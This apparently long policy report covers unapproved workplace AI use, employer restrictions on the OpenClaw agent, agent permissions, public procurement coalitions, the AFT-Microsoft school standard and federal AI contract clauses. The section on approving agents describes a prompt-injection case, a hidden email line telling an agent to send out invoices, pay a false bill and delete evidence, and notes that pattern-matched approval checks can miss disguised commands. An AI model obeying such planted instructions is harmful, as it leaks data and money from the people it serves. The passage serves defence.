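The same survey has some of the most detailed evidence on unapproved use. It had about 48,000 respondents, and its questions about work went to those with jobs. Of the employees who used AI at work, 70% used free public tools and 42% used tools from their employer, with some using both. Nearly half (48%) said they had uploaded company information, such as financial, sales or customer data, to a public AI tool at least once, though 14% had done so only rarely. In answer to another question, 44% admitted using AI "in ways that contravene policies or guidelines".

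Such behaviour was most common among employees whose organisation had banned generative AI, at 67%, compared with 56% where a policy guided its use and 33% where there was no policy. The University of Melbourne and KPMG suggest that outright bans may be ineffective. The comparison is weak evidence for that, because it seems to count only employees who use AI. Suppose a company of 100 people bans chatbots, 90 obey and 10 carry on. All ten users would be counted as breaking the rules, although the ban had worked on most of the staff. Employees without a policy also have none to contravene. The survey shows that some employees use AI despite a ban, but not whether bans reduce use.

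Other surveys give very different figures, mainly because they ask different questions. AIDAQ's *One in three uses AI at least once a week* describes a German survey in which 48% of employed people used AI at work. Of those users, 12% did so without their employer's knowledge, or about 6% of all employed people. Jobs and Skills Australia, a government agency, cites two private surveys from 2024 in which 27% of workers and 21% of white-collar workers used generative AI secretly. Technology vendors report much higher figures. Hale's *Companies are bringing in more AI than ever* (2026) reports that half of workers use unapproved tools every month, and Udinmwen's *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly* (2026) reports that two-thirds of office workers secretly use banned ones. Some of these vendors, like Wolters Kluwer, which surveyed health workers, profit from employers'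 worries, so the German and Australian figures are a safer guide to secret use, though all of them may be too low.

Employees can also use AI unofficially without hiding it or breaking a rule. *Low Barriers, High Stakes* (Arntz, Baum and colleagues, 2026) found, in a representative survey of nearly 10,000 German employees, that 64% used AI tools but only 20% used them frequently. It distinguishes formal adoption, which the employer leads, from informal adoption, which employees begin themselves. An employee who starts using a chatbot when the firm has never mentioned chatbots is an informal user but has not broken any rule.

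Employers are often unsure whether their staff use private AI accounts for work. Bitkom, a German technology industry association, asked 604 companies with at least 20 employees about this. According to Euro Security's *Shadow AI increasingly popular among employees* (2025), 8% said the practice was widespread, up from 4% a year earlier, and 17% knew of isolated cases. Another 17% did not know but assumed it happened. Fewer than a quarter had rules for using AI.

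Workers who hide their AI use give reasons that have little to do with company secrets. Jobs and Skills Australia cites a survey by Slack, the workplace messaging company, in which the most common reasons were that using AI feels like cheating and that workers feared seeming lazy or less competent. A longer list of approved tools would not ease these concerns, but a manager might by saying openly which tasks people may do with AI.

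Some workers also have more to lose from a ban than others. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025), an interview study of blind and low-vision software professionals, describes people who kept using AI where their companies prohibited it, because without it they would be slower than their sighted colleagues. Three of them used it on personal laptops to protect themselves. One participant, who sometimes supervises other employees, had "turned a blind eye" when colleagues seemed to be using AI responsibly. The interviews can't show how common this is. New York's schools exempted assistive technology from their moratorium for a similar reason, and employers could do the same.

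### The OpenClaw restrictions

By early 2026 employers also had to deal with OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent by the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger. According to *AI Freely Controls Computers* (Seo, 2026), it can read a user's email, manage a calendar, organise files and run commands on the computer. Because it is free, an employee can install it without the purchasing department knowing.

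In February 2026 three Korean companies restricted OpenClaw: the search engine company Naver, the messaging company Kakao and the second-hand marketplace Danggeun. Kakao said it had restricted the tool on its internal network and work devices "to protect the company's information assets". Seo relies on industry reports for Naver and Danggeun.

Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026) reported in March that Chinese government agencies and state-owned enterprises, including the largest banks, had told staff not to install OpenClaw on office devices. Several also told staff to report any copies already installed. The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026) adds that for some employees the ban covered personal phones on the company's network. These reports relied on unnamed people, and Reuters could not immediately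 verify them, according to Parashuraman's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026). There was no national ban, and China's industry ministry only warned about insecure installations of OpenClaw.

These employers do not reject all agents. By June, Naver had given its whole engineering unit Claude Code, which is also an agent that can edit files and run commands, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic opens a Seoul office as Claude spreads through Korean giants* (2026). Meta was reportedly encouraging its staff to use its own OpenClaw-like agent, according to Pearl's *Meta Is Reportedly Sending Mixed Messages to Employees on Tokenmaxxing* (2026). Employers likely treat OpenClaw differently because a company can control the accounts and settings of an agent it buys or builds, whereas each employee who installs OpenClaw sets it up differently.

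### What it means to approve an agent

A list entry reading "OpenClaw: approved" would give staff almost no guidance on what they may do with the agent. *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand* (2026), a security analysis, describes its tools for running commands and for reading, writing and editing files. The agent can use models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others, which differ in how often they guess or cheat. A useful approval would therefore name the model, the accounts the agent may connect to, what it may do in each, and who may give it instructions.

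An AI agent can mistake text it reads for instructions, because a language model receives its user's request and the documents it reads as one stream of text. Attackers exploit this by hiding instructions in emails and web pages, which is called prompt injection. According to The Online Citizen's *China restricts OpenClaw AI on government devices amid security concerns* (2026), security experts speak of a "lethal trifecta": access to private data, a way to communicate with the outside world, and exposure to unvetted content. An agent with all three can read a stranger's instruction, find the data and send it out, but removing any one of them prevents this.

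An accounts clerk at a building firm might use an agent to keep up with email from suppliers. One message could contain an instruction, in white text on a white background, for the agent to forward the last twenty invoices to an outside address, pay the attached bill and delete the message.

If the agent can only read the mailbox and show the clerk a summary, it can't do any of this. The attack could still distort the summary, for example by reporting that a supplier has a new bank account, but the clerk would have to believe it and make the payment. The read-only limit also has to cover everything the agent can reach. An agent that may open web pages could leak an invoice by loading a web address that contains the figures, even without permission to send email.

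Each further permission lets the hidden line do more damage, but most permissions have a narrower version that keeps much of the benefit.

| Permission added | What the hidden line could cause | Narrower version |
|---|---|---|
| Send email | The invoices go to the attacker from the clerk's own address | Write drafts that the clerk sends |
| Pay bills | The firm pays a false bill | Pay only existing suppliers, up to a limit |
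| Delete email | The clerk never sees the message | Move messages to a folder that keeps them for 30 days |

An agent with all three permissions could leak the invoices, pay the bill and remove the evidence while the clerk was away. Even without an attacker, if the clerk asks the agent to clear out old quotes and it misjudges which ones are old, the firm may lose a quote it needs in a dispute. Workplace lists barely address such errors, and agents make them much more harmful.

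OpenClaw can run its tools in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment that limits the harm they can do, but an employee can also configure the same software with administrator rights on a laptop logged in to the company's bank. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) describes incidents in which an attacker who obtained an access token could take complete control of someone's OpenClaw and run any code on the computer.

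Careful users can also get the configuration wrong. OpenClaw's rules apply at four levels (global, agent, session and tool), and complicated rules decide which level takes precedence. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) warns that this makes the policies hard to understand, and that an audit may miss a mistake because the fault is a mismatch between what the user meant and what the user wrote. In the clerk's firm, a general rule against payments might be useless if someone had written an exception for one agent and forgotten it. A permission may also stay valid across many sessions, and the agent may later use it for something the user did not expect, according to *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026). A clerk who allows one payment in March may not remember in June that the agent can still make payments.

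### Inventories, identities and sign-off

An employer that allows agents can keep an inventory of them, recording who owns each agent, which accounts it can reach and what it may do there. The Chinese order to report installed copies of OpenClaw was a crude way to start such an inventory. But people may not report an agent they expect to lose, and a network filter can easily miss one. If the company already allows traffic to OpenAI, for example, traffic from an unapproved agent that uses OpenAI's models may look approved. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) therefore presents an open detector that looks for unapproved agents on work computers. The detector could find the clerk's agent on an office laptop but not on a personal one, where the agent may still have the password to the clerk's work email.

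A second measure is to give each agent its own identity. If the clerk's agent logs in as the clerk, the bank's records will show that the clerk paid the false bill. If the agent has a separate account, the firm can see what the agent did, give it fewer rights than the clerk has, and shut it off without locking the clerk out. Microsoft announced a service for this, Entra Agent ID, in 2025.

The third is human sign-off, which makes the agent stop and ask before certain actions. OpenClaw has an approval step for high-risk operations, but it finds them by matching patterns, so a dangerous command in an unusual form might get through. The firm also has to enforce the stop in software outside the model, because the model can misread a chat request such as "ask me before you pay anything", and a hidden instruction can contradict it.

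Little public evidence shows how well these measures work in ordinary workplaces. Removing a permission needs the least evidence, because an agent without access to the bank can't pay anyone, whatever its model outputs. Sign-off depends on people paying attention, and there is reason to doubt they will. In the survey by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, 72% of employees who used AI admitted putting less effort into their work because they could rely on it. Nurses complained about Michigan's frequent sepsis alerts but often acted on San Diego's rarer ones. An agent that asks for approval forty times a day will probably get it every time. An employer should therefore reserve sign-off for actions that are costly or hard to undo, and could test approvers by occasionally sending them a harmless fake payment request and counting how many stop it.

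### Works councils and unions

Many of these controls also let an employer watch its workers. A log that can reveal a leak also shows how often an employee asks a chatbot for help, which matters to people who already worry that using AI looks lazy. In Germany, where employees can elect a works council to represent them, the Works Constitution Act gives the council a say over technical systems that can monitor staff. An employer that introduces company chatbot accounts with logs will usually have to reach an agreement with the council first.

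A case in Hamburg showed a gap in this right. An employer let its staff use ChatGPT through private accounts they set up themselves, under guidelines that required them to label work done with AI. The works council asked the labour court to make the employer block ChatGPT. In January 2024 the court refused, partly because the employer could not see what employees did in their private accounts and so could not use the accounts to monitor them. The council thus had less say over private accounts than it would have had over company ones, although private accounts were worse for the company's data. If other courts follow this reasoning, the many German firms that allow AI without providing it can avoid negotiating over much of its use.

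Unions can also bargain over the rules. The Writers Guild of America, which represents film and television writers, negotiated rules on AI in its 2023 contract with the Hollywood studios, after a 148-day strike. A writer could use AI if the company consented and the writer followed its policies, but the company could not require a writer to use it. The company also had to tell writers if any material it gave them came from AI, whereas most workplace policies require only staff to disclose AI use. The union could take a breach to arbitration, while employees who dislike an ordinary company policy can usually only complain to the managers who wrote it.

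The writers were mainly protecting their pay and credit, and their contract did not deal with agents that act through a worker's accounts. Such agents give unions new matters to bargain over. The clerk's union could ask for a separate identity for the agent, so that nobody is disciplined for a payment it made, and for a daily limit on how many approvals one person has to give. It could also ask the employer to use the logs only to investigate security problems, not to judge performance. That restriction would do little to weaken security, and staff might be more willing to report the agents they already use.

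## Cities and teachers' unions that negotiate terms together

A small city or school district has little power to change a software vendor's terms, just as one employee has little power to change an employer's. Some public buyers have begun to act together, as workers do in unions. Hundreds of governments now share questions and contract clauses for AI vendors, and in September 2026 a teachers' union negotiated terms with Microsoft that any American school district can adopt.

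### Buyers on their own

School districts have far more software than they can examine. Sequeira (2026), in *Schools Spend Billions on AI*, reports that the average American district had access to 3,001 digital tools, but students and teachers each used only four on average. The figures come from Instructure, which sells the Canvas learning platform, and cover all software, not only AI.

Carol Birks, the superintendent in Allentown, Pennsylvania, told Sequeira that responsibility for choosing AI tools falls "entirely back on the individual school district". Allentown has a two-stage review and insists that vendors not train models on student data. Districts with fewer staff are more likely to accept what the vendor offers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Prioritize Student Safety in K-12 Education By Establishing AI Procurement Guardrails* warns that thousands of districts negotiate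 separately with sophisticated vendors, and that smaller districts are especially vulnerable to unverified assurances. The policy memo gives no figure for how often that happens. It recommends that states write standard contract clauses and help districts assess products.

A district can run a useful test without a statistician. Sumner County in Tennessee tried an AI reading tool called Coursemojo in one sixth-grade classroom for five days, then in half of its sixth-grade classrooms. The other half could serve as a comparison group. But unless Sumner publishes its results, the next district that considers Coursemojo will have to run its own test.

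### How AI gets past a city's review

Cities have purchasing departments, but much of their AI never reaches them. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, interviewed 19 employees of seven American cities between December 2023 and June 2024. In a full tender, a city publishes its requirements, staff score the bids, and the city negotiates a contract with the winner. The interviewees described several ways for AI to arrive without all of these steps:

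- **Small purchases.** Staff can spend up to a set amount on a city payment card without a tender, and many AI subscriptions cost less than that. One IT director said that the department had little oversight of such purchases, or even knowledge of them.
- **Free tools and gifts.** An employee of one city used a free transcription tool that could have passed residents' information to the vendor.
- **Borrowed contracts.** A city can "piggyback" on a contract that another government has already negotiated, often without adding terms of its own.
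- **Upgrades.** A vendor adds AI to software the city already has under contract. Six interviewees had struggled to turn off such features in software their cities needed.

Johnson and colleagues conclude that cities acquire most AI through such routes. Their nineteen interviews can't establish what share of AI cities acquire this way, and the sample leans towards large cities. But the interviews do show that the gaps come from rules a city can change. One city put even donated software through a central review because a gift still comes with a contract.

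When a city did ask questions, many vendors refused to share information about their training data, whether they would train models on the city's data, or how accurate their systems were for different groups of residents. One contract turned out to allow the city only five support calls. Answers could also be hard to use. A privacy specialist asked vendors for a standard measure of statistical fit but didn't know what value would be good enough.

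One city stopped paying for Zoom because staff were uncomfortable with its AI notetaker. In another, city policy required an AI review before any purchase, and the official in charge refused to buy from a vendor that called basic performance figures "proprietary". Reviewers in other cities could only advise, and purchases went ahead even when vendors failed to meet the city's standards. More bargaining power with vendors would not have helped those reviewers, because their own colleagues could overrule them.

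Even a large city can have this problem. On August 27, 2026, the New York State Comptroller published a follow-up to a 2023 audit of how New York City's agencies govern AI. The city had only partly implemented each of the audit's three recommendations, according to Smart Cities Dive, a trade news site. It still had to set requirements for approving AI tools, procedures for checking data quality, and ways to monitor accuracy and bias. City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* adds that some risk assessments were voluntary and that the city relied on agencies to report their own AI tools.

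City officials replied that their latest annual report, in March, listed a record number of algorithmic tools. Agencies may have been using more tools or reporting them better, but nobody can tell which without a complete inventory. The state government has a similar problem. Only 13 of its roughly 100 agencies reported AI that could directly affect the public, according to *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use* (Zou, 2026). The city was due to open an Office of Algorithmic Accountability by June to analyse agencies' tools and take complaints. By late summer, the city had budgeted for six posts but announced little else.

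### The GovAI Coalition

In 2023, staff in San José, California, asked companies how their AI products handled privacy and data, and found the companies reluctant to say. Officials elsewhere had met the same reluctance, and San José invited them to a meeting that November. About 50 agencies took part, according to the City of San José's *Government AI Coalition*. The group had more than 150 members when it published its first documents in March 2024, according to a Carnegie Endowment (2024) article co-written by a San José employee. It has since grown to more than 600 public bodies. Companies can also join, but the city excludes them from activities that may involve procurement so that they remain eligible for later tenders.

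The coalition's two main tools for buyers are the GovAI FactSheet, a form where vendors describe their products, and a Vendor Agreement, a set of clauses that a city can add to its usual contract. The clauses require the vendor to have a plan for AI incidents, fix any that occur, and give the city a way to monitor and audit the system.

Suppose a town wants software that checks building permit applications. Its technology office sends the vendor the 23 questions on the FactSheet. The vendor of one such product wrote that its model had learned from "historical project files shared by the permitting departments of municipalities". This is more than most vendors disclose, but the town should also ask which municipalities, because a model trained on applications for city tower blocks may do badly on applications for barns. The town can then run the software on last year's applications, compare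 the results with its inspectors' decisions, and attach the clauses before it signs. The last step in the GovAI Coalition's quick-start guide is for agencies to share their experiences with the other members.

Most of the cities that Johnson and colleagues interviewed planned to adopt only the clauses they considered most important. The clauses also have no effect when an employee buys with a city card, because the employee accepts the vendor's terms.

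Vendors fill in the FactSheet, but often give little of the information a buyer needs. *Disclosure or Marketing?* examined the 39 sheets that the coalition had received by October 2025 and scored each from one to three on several subjects. Sixteen sheets got the top score for explaining the product's purpose, but 22 got the lowest score for training data and 22 got the lowest for testing. Twenty-one sheets gave no performance results, and 18 of those mentioned a measure of performance without giving a number. None of the vendors that reported results had used a public dataset, so a buyer could not compare "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" with a rival's figure. Some vendors left answers blank or supplied broken links.

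In interviews for the same study, vendors gave two understandable reasons. Competitors can read what a company tells a government, in the coalition's registry or through a public records request. And a vendor that builds on another company's model may not know how that company trained it. A larger coalition can't supply that information, but its members could refuse to buy until the vendor gets it.

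So far the coalition's members have shared paperwork more than bargaining power. In practice, vendors have to submit a FactSheet to join the coalition or sell to its members, which does put pressure on them. But the coalition mainly checks that the sheet is complete and leaves each government to judge the answers, so a vendor whose FactSheet gives little detail can still find buyers. That vendor would risk losing far more business if even 50 members agreed not to buy without test results.

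The coalition also has few people to take on more work. According to San Jose Spotlight's *San Jose wants to spin off AI policy initiative*, volunteers run it, and the city has proposed turning it into a non-profit with its own staff.

### Fifty buyers and one defect

Buyers that don't negotiate together can still gain a lot by sharing what they find. Suppose 50 cities buy the same permit software, which wrongly rejects some applications for wheelchair ramps. Each city tests it independently and has a 5% chance of noticing the defect. The chance that all 50 miss it is 0.95^50, or about 8%, so there is about a 92% chance that at least one city finds it and can tell the others.

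On average, two or three of the 50 cities will find the defect. If they switch the software off without telling the others, the remaining 47 or so will go on rejecting ramps. A shared list of faults raises each city's chance of knowing about the defect from 5% to 92%, without any city doing more testing.

The calculation also depends on the cities making separate checks. A shared form saves them time but doesn't replace separate tests. If all 50 cities only read the same FactSheet, and there is a 5% chance that the vendor disclosed the defect in it, the chance that any city learns of the defect stays near 5%. If 40 cities only read the sheet and the other ten also run their own tests, the chance is about 43%.

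Shared reports can also be wrong. If each city had a 2% chance of reporting a fault that did not exist, 50 cities would produce at least one false report about 64% of the time. A useful report therefore has to describe the test so that another city can repeat it. The vendor should also have a chance to reply.

*Disclosure or Marketing?* recommends that the coalition help governments share their experiences as purchasers. For example, one city that Johnson and colleagues studied used AI to detect gunshots. The vendor supplied no evaluation, so staff devised their own measures and monitored the system. Any other city with the same system could use those measures. Non-disclosure agreements like those New York City school officials cited could prevent this kind of sharing, so buyers who want to share what they learn should secure the right to do so before they sign.

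### Microsoft and the American Federation of Teachers

The American Federation of Teachers (AFT), a union with 1.8 million members, does not buy software for schools, but companies that do sell to schools want teachers to use their products. By September 2026, these companies also had reason to worry about losing the market. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 250 child-safety experts and groups had called in April for a moratorium on AI in schools, and that the two largest districts had just restricted AI. On September 9, the union and Microsoft announced protections after what the AFT described as months of intense negotiations.

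The National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026) is the agreement itself. The academy is the union's AI training centre, and it signed the agreement with Microsoft. The main terms come with exceptions:

| Subject | What Microsoft promises | Exception or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Training AI models | Not to use student or educator data | It may use the data to improve safety and security features |
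| Usage records | Not to train generative models or build profiles with them | It may use records without identifying details to improve products |
| Tracking and biometrics | Not to monitor behaviour, build long-term profiles or collect face or voice data | The district can approve exceptions in writing, and two public-speaking coaches are exempt |
| AI agents | To turn off, by default, actions that affect systems outside Microsoft's own on a student's behalf | A district administrator can turn them on |
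| AI companions | Not to offer features designed to create emotional attachment | None |
| Deletion | To erase data within 180 days of a district's request | It may keep data the law requires or a safety investigation needs |
| Data breaches | To notify the district within 72 hours | The first notice may be incomplete |

The agreement's definitions limit it to AI services that Microsoft designs and markets primarily for education. The largest exclusion is general-purpose software for office work, communication and search, even when a school pays for it. The agreement therefore does little about AI features in everyday software, which Los Angeles found hard to block. Word and Outlook seem to be excluded, so a district should ask Microsoft in writing which products count.

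Like New York City's review of school software, it also does not require evidence that a product helps anyone learn. But it does require Microsoft to pay for a peer-reviewed study, within a year, of how well its school products work for different groups of students. The academy or a university chooses the researchers, and Microsoft may not influence or delay what they publish. The study could give buyers better evidence than the vendor's own figures.

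### Who can enforce the terms

Microsoft's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools*, a fact sheet, states that from November 1, 2026, any American district can add the protections to a new or existing contract without renegotiating it. A district has to ask for the protections before they apply and it can enforce them.

If Microsoft then breaks the terms, the district can seek damages, and can end the contract if the company does not fix the problem. The district's remedies are those in its own contract with Microsoft, so any cap on damages in that contract presumably still applies. If a district never asks, only the academy and the union can act. They must give Microsoft reasonable time to correct a breach, and may then remove it from the standard and announce the removal. They can also go to court immediately to stop serious continuing harm.

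Both parties have described the agreement as stronger than it is. Microsoft lists "10 contractually enforceable protections for schools", but the list includes plain-language guides for families and the independent study, which no district can enforce under the agreement. The union announced that students "can never be tracked", but a district can approve tracking. Still, a small district gets terms it could hardly have negotiated alone, and the agreement comes with a 25-step checklist that any district could copy when introducing a product.

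Microsoft can leave the standard on 60 days' notice, and the agreement expires after two years unless both sides renew it. The ban on training with student data continues permanently. A district that wants the other protections to last should write them into its own contract before Microsoft leaves or the agreement expires, and state that they survive Microsoft's departure.

A district must also be able to detect a breach, but it can't see whether Microsoft has trained a model on its students' essays. The agreement provides for independent certification of Microsoft's security and for a yearly statement, signed by a senior officer, that the company has not used the data for training. The statement goes to the academy, and only if the academy asks for it. The certificate specific to AI management is not due until the end of 2027.

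Sparks (2026), in *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI*, raises another doubt, about the records that Microsoft may keep after removing identifying details. AI models can often identify someone by combining pieces of anonymous information. In one of Sparks's examples, a student's essay describes a family fight on holiday in Maine and shows signs of dyslexia. Another teacher separately asks for help with a letter to a child whose parents decided to divorce after such a holiday. Together, the essay and the request could reveal the student's identity, disability and family troubles. No study has tested this with student data, and the agreement defines usage records as data that nobody can reasonably link to an individual. The example is a reason to check how Microsoft applies that definition, but it isn't evidence of a failure.

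Michael Mulgrew, who leads the union's New York City branch and helped announce the agreement, still supports the city's moratorium on student AI. He wants teachers trained in AI to review the products before anyone considers lifting it.

### Claude for Teachers

When Microsoft signed the standard, Anthropic and OpenAI had not, although Randi Weingarten, the AFT's president, said both were willing to make such an agreement. Anthropic has made separate commitments for Claude for Teachers, a free version of its chatbot for school staff. In *Claude for Teachers*, the company promises not to train models on teachers' conversations, sell student data or use student data for advertising. Students cannot have accounts. A district that sets up an account for all its teachers can audit Anthropic's controls once a year, and if the district leaves, Anthropic deletes its data within 30 days unless the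 law requires otherwise.

Teachers can also sign up for the free product alone and accept the terms themselves. In the cities that Johnson and colleagues studied, free products that one employee could adopt without a purchase escaped review. Individual sign-up caused confusion in this case too. Anthropic first advertised the product with examples of teachers analysing student data. On August 28, 2026, it changed the examples to use data without identifying details and explained that a teacher needs authorisation from the school or district to use identifiable student information.

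A teacher with an individual account might upload 30 essays for help with feedback. If the essays identify the students who wrote them, the teacher may be breaking the district's rules or FERPA, the federal student privacy law, even if Anthropic keeps all its promises. Deleting the names may not be enough, as the essay about Maine suggests. The vendor's promises cover what it does with the data, but the district has to decide whether the teacher may share it at all.

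A district account makes that decision clearer and lets administrators choose which features teachers can use. Once the district has verified its email domain, teachers cannot open new personal accounts with a school address. The district can also read any teacher's chats. A union that negotiates over student privacy may therefore want to negotiate over its members' privacy too.

### Who pays for the training

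The union created the academy in 2025 through a five-year, $23 million partnership with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. These companies therefore help pay for the body that administers the standard covering their products.

The AFT's *National Academy for AI Instruction FAQs* (2025) calls the partnership a matter of "strategic necessity, not blind trust". The union argues that AI is coming to schools anyway and that teachers will have no influence over it if they stay out of negotiations. The agreement supports this view, since Microsoft accepted a study it cannot control and a permanent ban on training AI with student data. Another vendor that wants the union's approval now has to match those terms.

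Critics can see the same money as a way to win over teachers, who will learn to use AI at a centre funded by the companies that sell it. *American Federation of Teachers (AFT) Partnerships with Ed Tech Companies, 2022-25* (2025), a blog's compilation of public sources, notes that neither the contracts nor a full account of the money was public. The exclusion of general-purpose software could mean that the companies have captured the union that is supposed to oversee them, or that the union could not get a better deal.

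We can't tell from the text of the agreement which reading is right. The union could greatly strengthen its case by publishing the funding contracts and showing that the academy would keep running if a sponsor withdrew. Otherwise it may hesitate to remove Microsoft from the standard after a serious breach, because it could lose part of its training budget.

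## The United States government as a buyer of AI

Cities and school districts band together because each is too small to have much influence over a large vendor alone. The federal government, a far bigger customer, spends more than $100 billion a year on information technology. It can attach conditions to that money without a new law from Congress, so an administration can also change them quickly. Between 2024 and 2026, the government replaced its rules for using AI, drafted a contract clause and rewrote it twice, and blacklisted a leading American developer in a dispute over how the military could use the company's models.

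### Rules for agencies

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, sends agencies memos that set the rules for using and buying AI. In March 2024, under President Biden, it issued M-24-10, which required agencies to appoint a chief AI officer, publish a yearly inventory of their AI, and take precautions with any AI that could affect people's rights or safety. M-24-18, on buying AI, followed that autumn. The Trump administration replaced both in April 2025 with M-25-21 on use and M-25-22 on purchasing.

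Much of the procedure survived the change of president. OMB now requires the precautions for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Suppose the Department of Veterans Affairs wants a model to recommend which disability claims to deny. Before using it, the department must test it under realistic conditions. If the vendor will not share the code, staff can feed the model old claims and study its answers. The department must also write an impact assessment that covers the model's purpose, expected benefits, data, costs and effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone who did not help develop the model reviews the assessment, and an official accepts the remaining risk in writing. Once the model is running, the department must monitor it, make sure trained staff can intervene, and give veterans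 a way to appeal.

The two administrations differed more on discrimination and on what agencies owe the public.

| | 2024 memo (M-24-10) | 2025 memo (M-25-21) |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and impact assessment before use | Required | Required |
| Discrimination | Agencies look for it, reduce it, and stop using the AI if they cannot | Agencies consider civil rights as one part of the impact assessment |
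| People the AI affects | Agencies consult them, tell them about decisions that go against them, and let them opt out where practicable | Agencies seek feedback from users and the public where appropriate |
| Deadline for AI already in use | December 1, 2024 | April 3, 2026 |

Under either memo, an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or seriously impede critical operations. The agency must publish a summary of its waivers, so outsiders can at least see that it has made an exception. A much larger exception is that neither memo covers national security systems, so many of the military's most dangerous uses of AI never go through this procedure.

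M-25-22 applies the rules to contracts. Vendors may not train commercial models on an agency's non-public data without the agency's explicit consent, and agencies must avoid becoming dependent on one supplier. OMB also declared a policy of buying American AI where possible. The General Services Administration (GSA) based the contract clause it proposed in 2026 on this memo, according to *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

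### What agencies have reported

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has found that agencies do not always follow such rules. In December 2023 it reported that 20 of the 23 agencies it reviewed had listed about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI, but 15 of the 20 inventories contained incomplete or inaccurate data. These errors undermine the other precautions too, because an agency cannot test a model it does not know about.

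By the end of 2024, the government's combined inventory listed more than 1,700 uses of AI. Agencies themselves decide which uses affect rights or safety, and they put 227 in that category. An office with a deadline has a reason to avoid that label by deciding that its model only advises staff. In July 2025 GAO looked at 11 agencies and found that their reported uses had almost doubled in a year, from 571 to 1,110, while uses of generative AI had risen from 32 to 282. Better record-keeping may explain some of the increase. Officials also told GAO that they had trouble finding the technical resources and money for generative AI, and agencies need both to carry out the tests in the White House memos.

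These numbers show how much AI agencies have but, like the hospitals' survey answers, they can't show whether the tests were any good.

### The clause of March 2026

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other agencies can buy from, including a large catalogue called the Multiple Award Schedule. On March 6, 2026, it published a draft clause for AI contracts, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*. School districts and hospitals that have struggled to get answers from vendors would welcome parts of it.

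Within 30 days of winning the contract, the contractor would have to name every AI system it used on it. It would also have to disclose whether anyone had modified the system to comply with a foreign or commercial regulatory framework, presumably including changes made for the EU's AI Act. If an agent or a reasoning model did the work, the agency would get a summary of the intermediate steps, including which model handled the request and which sources it used.

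Before replacing a model, the contractor would have to make a reasonable effort to let the agency run the old and new versions side by side, for 30 days if the change was major and 15 if it was minor. The contractor would also have to report within a week any change that materially weakened the model's safety guardrails, made its outputs more biased or reduced their truthfulness. A similar overlap let four health systems compare the two versions of the sepsis alert.

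Under the data rules, the government would own everything its staff typed in and everything the AI produced. The vendor could not train models on this material or use it for marketing, and its employees could read it only when strictly necessary. At the end of the contract, the vendor would delete the data and certify the deletion in writing.

The draft would require contractors to report security incidents to the federal cybersecurity agency within 72 hours and send daily updates until each incident was resolved. But GSA borrowed its definition of an incident from a law on information security. That definition would clearly cover a stolen password but might not cover a model that wrongly recommended denying 500 claims. For problems like this, the draft required only a channel through which agencies could report "operational concerns".

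Other parts of the draft went much further than protecting the government's data. They would have limited contractors to AI "developed and produced in the United States", with no components that a foreign entity had made, developed or controlled. Few vendors could have honestly promised this, because AI products commonly use open-source software that programmers from many countries contribute to.

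GSA's neutrality rule applied a July 2025 executive order against what President Trump called "woke AI". The AI had to be truthful and nonpartisan, and could not favour "ideological dogmas such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion". Agencies could test it at any time with their own questions, which they could keep secret. Secrecy makes sense because a vendor that knows the questions can prepare its model for them. But a vendor that failed could lose the contract and have to pay for removing its system without seeing the test. The rule also named only one side's "dogmas", which made it easy to suspect that agencies would test for bias in only one direction.

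### Any lawful purpose

The most contentious term gave the government a licence to use the AI "for any lawful Government purpose". GSA added that the system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the vendor's discretionary policies. The clause would also override any conflicting terms set by the contractor or the model's supplier.

A chatbot may refuse a request because a separate filter blocks it or because standing instructions forbid it, and a vendor could remove either fairly easily. Refusals that come from training are harder to change. The draft banned refusals but stated that the ban did not require vendors to retrain a model or alter its weights, the numbers that training produces. Retraining is the most direct way to fix some refusals, so a vendor whose model still refused because of its training could reasonably have wondered whether it was in breach.

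*GSA's New AI Clause*, by another law firm, Baker Botts, summarises the clause's effect as "Vendor safety policies are overridden". It gives the hypothetical example of a 200-person company that sells a document tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company would be responsible for its AI developer's compliance with the whole clause, even though it had bought access to the model by clicking "accept" on terms it could not negotiate. GSA could hold a small vendor responsible for the rest of the supply chain without being able to give it any power over the developer.

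A paragraph at the end of the draft softened the licence by letting an agency and a vendor agree to change the licensing and data terms for a particular order. A cautious agency could have accepted a developer's limit on surveillance, for example. The two sides could not have changed the ban on foreign AI or the neutrality rules. The draft would still have changed the default, because a vendor would have needed the agency's consent to keep its limits.

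### What survived the comments

GSA had given vendors two weeks to comment. After they asked for more time, it extended the deadline to April 3 and left the clause out of the spring update to its catalogue. On June 17 it published a redraft and invited comments again. *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026) reports that the redraft dropped the ban on refusals and the licence for any lawful purpose. Under the redraft, agencies could use the AI only for the purposes defined in their contract or order, and only with the features the vendor offers commercially, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

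More than 75 comments followed. In *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, Will (2026) reported that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still had major objections, including to the neutrality rules and the possible exclusion of open-source AI. Palantir, which sells data analysis software to the government, wanted GSA to withdraw the clause.

GSA issued a final version at the end of September as a "class deviation", which lets the agency use a clause before formal rulemaking. Contracting officers could use this version immediately, it took effect on October 19, and a formal process with another round of comments will follow (Will 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*).

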